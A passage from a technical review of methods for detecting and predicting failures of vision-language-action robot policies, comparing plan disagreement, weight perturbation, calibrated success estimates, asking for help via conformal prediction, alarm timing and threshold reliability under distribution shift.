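| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The combined detector beat the best slower method on only two tasks. With X-VLA it did so on five of six, though by at most 0.02. The comparison is demanding because the best slower method varies between tasks, and a developer would not know in advance which one to use. The slower methods draw 32 samples at each step, which is too many for real-time control. The combined detector increases π0.5's planning time from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

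Adding the feature distance to plan disagreement made the detector much worse on Blocks and Kitchen. A random detector's score on this measure equals the share of rollouts that fail, which was about half for Kitchen, so the feature distance was barely informative there. The feature distance was more useful when the robot kept repeating a failed movement, because successive plans can then agree.

The results also depended on the thresholds, which Seligmann and colleagues set using only 20 successful rollouts per task. One unusual success can push a threshold too high. On Blocks and Kitchen, the feature distance caught only 3% and 1% of π0.5's failures at its threshold, and nearly all of the combined detector's alarms came from plan disagreement. On Mixer, the combined detector caught 33% of failures, compared with 77% for a method based on the entropy of sampled actions. On Drawer, it caught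 69% of failures but also flagged 33% of successes, although the target for each score was to flag 5%.

Both scores can miss a failure when the features look familiar and the plans agree. Seligmann and colleagues give examples of this: a robot may confidently stop or ignore its instruction, as some did on LIBERO-Plus.

### Changing the weights or sampling more actions

A policy that creates plans from random noise can produce several plans for the same camera image, and a detector can measure how much they differ. But all the plans come from the same weights, so if the policy has memorised where a plate usually stands, every plan may go there even after someone has moved it. The plans can also differ harmlessly, for instance when the robot could go around an obstacle on either side.

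Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore vary the weights $\theta$. For an action $a$ and an observation $x$, the total variance splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(a\mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{different noise, same weights}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{different weights}}.$$

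Sampling from one model provides information only about the first term. To get at the second, Lee and Har make four altered copies of the policy by adding small random matrices to some of its weights:

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^\top.$$

The entries of $A$ and $B$ are random, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change. $A$ and $B$ have only 64 columns each, so the program stores far fewer random numbers than if it altered every weight separately. All five models plan from the same noise, but only the original policy moves the robot. The score is the average variance between the five models' planned actions.

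These copies are a rough substitute for retrained models, because their weights are all close to those of one trained policy and may no longer fit the training data. Large changes to the weights could make the copies disagree even on familiar inputs, while small changes might leave a memorised error in every copy.

In tests with π0.5 on 6,000 simulated rollouts from LIBERO-PRO, the method's AUROC averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the variance between sampled plans. The method scored higher in all 12 test conditions. The largest difference, 0.640 against 0.484, was in a condition with moved objects.

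The comparison with another sampling method was closer. Using the entropy of the sampled gripper positions, instead of the variance of the actions, gave an average of 0.843 and beat weight perturbation in six of the 12 conditions. This better summary of the samples removes more than half of the gap between 0.814 and 0.866.

Lee and Har gave a black cup to a real robot that had learned to put a green cup in a box. Weight perturbation predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.862, better than both sampling methods but worse than a simpler detector of unfamiliar features, which reached 0.948. That detector had averaged only 0.736 in simulation, perhaps because unfamiliarity is a better sign of failure when there is only one task. Weight perturbation requires no training, but it needed a different strength on the real robot, 0.1 instead of 0.6. Lee and Har chose this strength using 20 successes and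 10 failures. At a strength of 0.3, the AUROC on those rollouts was only 0.40.

### Estimating the chance of success

A calibrated probability of success would be more useful than an arbitrary score, because a developer could weigh it directly against the consequences of a failure. The probabilities that some policies assign to their own actions are a poor substitute. In *SAFE*'s tests on unseen tasks, four scores based on OpenVLA's action probabilities had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54.

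Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate the probability from how often similar situations occurred in successful demonstrations. They assign random labels of +1 or −1 to every step of the demonstrations and train a small network to predict them from the policy's features and the step number. If a situation occurs $n$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $n$ labels, and the expected square of that average is $1/n$. The squared prediction is therefore about 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times. A second step converts the average or maximum of these values so far, $u$, into a probability:

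$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha u-\beta}}.$$

The developer fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to a small set of labelled successes and failures.

On ordinary LIBERO tasks with π0.5, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.876 for detecting failures, a Brier score of 0.068 and a calibration error of 0.062. Always predicting the average success rate gave a worse Brier score (0.094) but a better calibration error (0.017), even though a constant prediction cannot identify any failures.

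In the tests on LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, Huang and colleagues refitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each shifted set of tasks, using labelled rollouts from that same set, so the results do not show whether calibration would hold under a shift without refitting. After refitting, the Brier scores for π0.5 were low, at 0.025 and 0.041, so the underlying score still carried information about success. Log loss was high under changes in lighting and meaning, probably because of a few confident but wrong predictions, which it penalises heavily.

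The results on a real robot are less impressive than they first appear. The last column below shows $p(1-p)$, the Brier score of always predicting the task's overall success rate $p$.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

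VLAConf did not beat the constant prediction on any of the three tasks, though the constant prediction benefits from hindsight. The score on the cup task is low mainly because the robot rarely failed.

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, instead trains the policy to be less confident when it is failing. OpenVLA chooses a value for each of seven parts of a movement, and its confidence $c$ is the average probability of the chosen values. The training compares moments from successful and failed rollouts of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through, and minimises

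$$\big[\max(0,\ 0.2 - c_{\text{success}} + c_{\text{failure}})\big]^2.$$

The loss is zero once confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful rollout. On 100 held-out starting states, the AUROC for failures was 0.739 after training, compared with 0.449 for a similar confidence score before training. A linear probe on the original policy's features reached 0.644, and the difference from 0.739 could be due to chance.

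The training also changes how the robot moves. The success rate averaged 55% across three training runs, compared with 58% before it, though a difference this small could be due to chance. CalVLA's evaluation measures how well confidence ranks rollouts, but it doesn't test calibration, meaning whether a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of success. Godwin tested CalVLA on the same ten simulated tasks used for training, so its behaviour under shift is unknown.

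### Asking before acting

Some failures begin with an unclear instruction. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, watching for erratic movement will not prevent it from heating the metal one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that asks a person to choose when more than one plan is plausible:

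1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. Conformal prediction provides a threshold, and the program keeps every option at or above it.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal one, both remain, so the robot asks. If there is only one bowl and the model gives it 0.9, the robot proceeds.

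For tasks with several steps, the ordinary guarantee would fail because each action affects what the robot observes next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one calibration example and score it by the lowest probability the model assigned to any correct step. If the correct steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the task's score would be 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 or less would then keep the correct option at every step.

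With 400 calibration scenarios, the method guarantees a chosen rate of task completion for 99% of the calibration sets a developer might draw. In experiments, the robot needed 10% to 24% less help than with the comparison methods. The guarantee assumes that people always choose correctly and that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. It covers only the choice of plan, so the robot may still choose the right bowl and then drop it. If the model gives a wrong option a high probability and every other option a low one, the robot will act without asking for help.

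*CoFineLLM* (2025) builds on this approach by using conformal prediction while fine-tuning the language model. It constructs its prediction sets in the same way, from scenarios drawn independently from one distribution, so it still depends on new scenarios coming from that distribution.

### Does the alarm come in time?

An alarm after a robot has dropped a bowl may allow a retry, but it can't prevent the drop. AUROC for whole rollouts doesn't distinguish between early and late alarms. In Lee and Har's simulations, alarms for detected failures came, on average, 56% of the way through the rollout. That may still be after the mistake that caused the failure, because a robot can continue long after its task can no longer succeed.

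In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured timing more directly. They used a language model, Gemini, to mark when the responsible mistake became apparent in recordings of failed rollouts, and they counted an alarm only if it came by then. Unlike SAFE, which trains on entire failed rollouts, their detector, VLA-TuG, trains on them only up to that moment, because later data could teach it to recognise failures that have already happened.

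The table gives the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of a rollout would score 20%. Each cell gives the result for familiar tasks, then for new ones.

| Test | SAFE | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 76, 35 | 75, 48 |
| LIBERO, GR00T | 74, 51 | 71, 47 |
| LIBERO-X, new type of skill | 63, 30 | 68, 39 |
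| Real robot | 45, 25 | 48, 26 |

VLA-TuG did better on new tasks in three of these four tests. On the real robot, however, the difference was negligible, and both detectors were only slightly better than random alarms. The large drops in performance from familiar to new tasks suggest that some of what detectors learn about failure is specific to particular tasks.

Early warning and accuracy can also conflict. For X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, Seligmann and colleagues found that comparing the distributions of successive sampled plans separated failures from successes almost perfectly. Their own combined detector was less accurate but raised alarms earlier.

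### What happens after the alarm?

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the harm. In the example with 1,000 rollouts, the detector interrupts 95 successes to catch 45 failures. If the fallback prevents every failure it is used on, the alarms are worthwhile when preventing a failure does at least 2.1 times as much good as a needless interruption does harm. If it prevents only half of them, the required ratio doubles to 4.2. That condition might easily hold for a short pause beside a table but might not for a stop on a busy road.

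Huang and colleagues simulated a fallback in which an expert policy briefly takes control. Without help, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of 300 rollouts. Intervening in the 10% that VLAConf rated riskiest raised this to 94.7%, or 18 more successes from 30 interventions. Intervening in a random 9% raised it to only 89.7%. With interventions in 30% of rollouts, the success rate was 92.0%, lower than with the 10% rated riskiest. The researchers chose the riskiest rollouts after examining complete recordings, which a robot could not do during deployment.

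The fallback has to be better than the original policy in the situations where the detector triggers it. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) therefore judge an uncertainty score by how much a stronger policy improves or worsens the outcome. They estimate uncertainty from how far the policy's features are from those in the demonstrations. This estimate was about as useful as disagreement between two separately trained policies, and up to 50 times faster to calculate.

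Keller and colleagues also found that a score can do well on standard LIBERO tests mainly by recognising which tasks the demonstrations cover poorly. The tests are a weaker measure of whether a score can identify the risky attempts within one task, because chance strongly affects individual outcomes. A score that does well on these tests could therefore be useful for deciding which tasks to give a robot but not for deciding when to interrupt it.

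Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated more specific interventions. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp. In one demonstration, an alarm paused a robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom. A correction moved the gripper towards the mushroom, and the policy then resumed and picked it up. The researchers showed only individual demonstrations and did not measure how often such corrections succeed.

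### Do thresholds hold in a new setting?

After a shift, a detector can still rank rollouts well by risk of failure while its old threshold causes too many false alarms or missed failures. Lee and Har set their thresholds on successful rollouts in ordinary LIBERO and kept them unchanged for LIBERO-PRO. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 90% in the best conditions and 61% in one where objects had moved, compared with 50% for guessing. The conformal limit on false alarms applied only to ordinary LIBERO.

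Podolinsky and colleagues tested alarm thresholds in 14 train-and-test splits of LIBERO-X. An ordinary conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of the splits on familiar tasks, depending on the target, and in at most 21% on new tasks. It is expected to miss the target in some splits even without a shift, because its guarantee holds only on average over many calibration sets. Their alternative chooses a threshold only if the calibration data support both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. When it returned a threshold, it always met both targets on familiar tasks, and it met the false-alarm target on new tasks in 40% to 86% of those cases.

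These percentages make the alternative look somewhat better than it is, because for most targets it returned no threshold in four to seven of the 14 splits, which were probably the harder ones. Still, when it returns no threshold, a developer learns that the detector is not good enough for the chosen targets.

The share of alarms that are correct doesn't reliably show whether a threshold still works, because it also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the robot from the first example moves to a new home, where 40% of its rollouts fail, and the detector now catches only 60% of failures and flags 30% of successes. In 1,000 rollouts, it raises 240 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so 57% of its alarms are correct, up from 32%. But it misses 160 failures instead of five.
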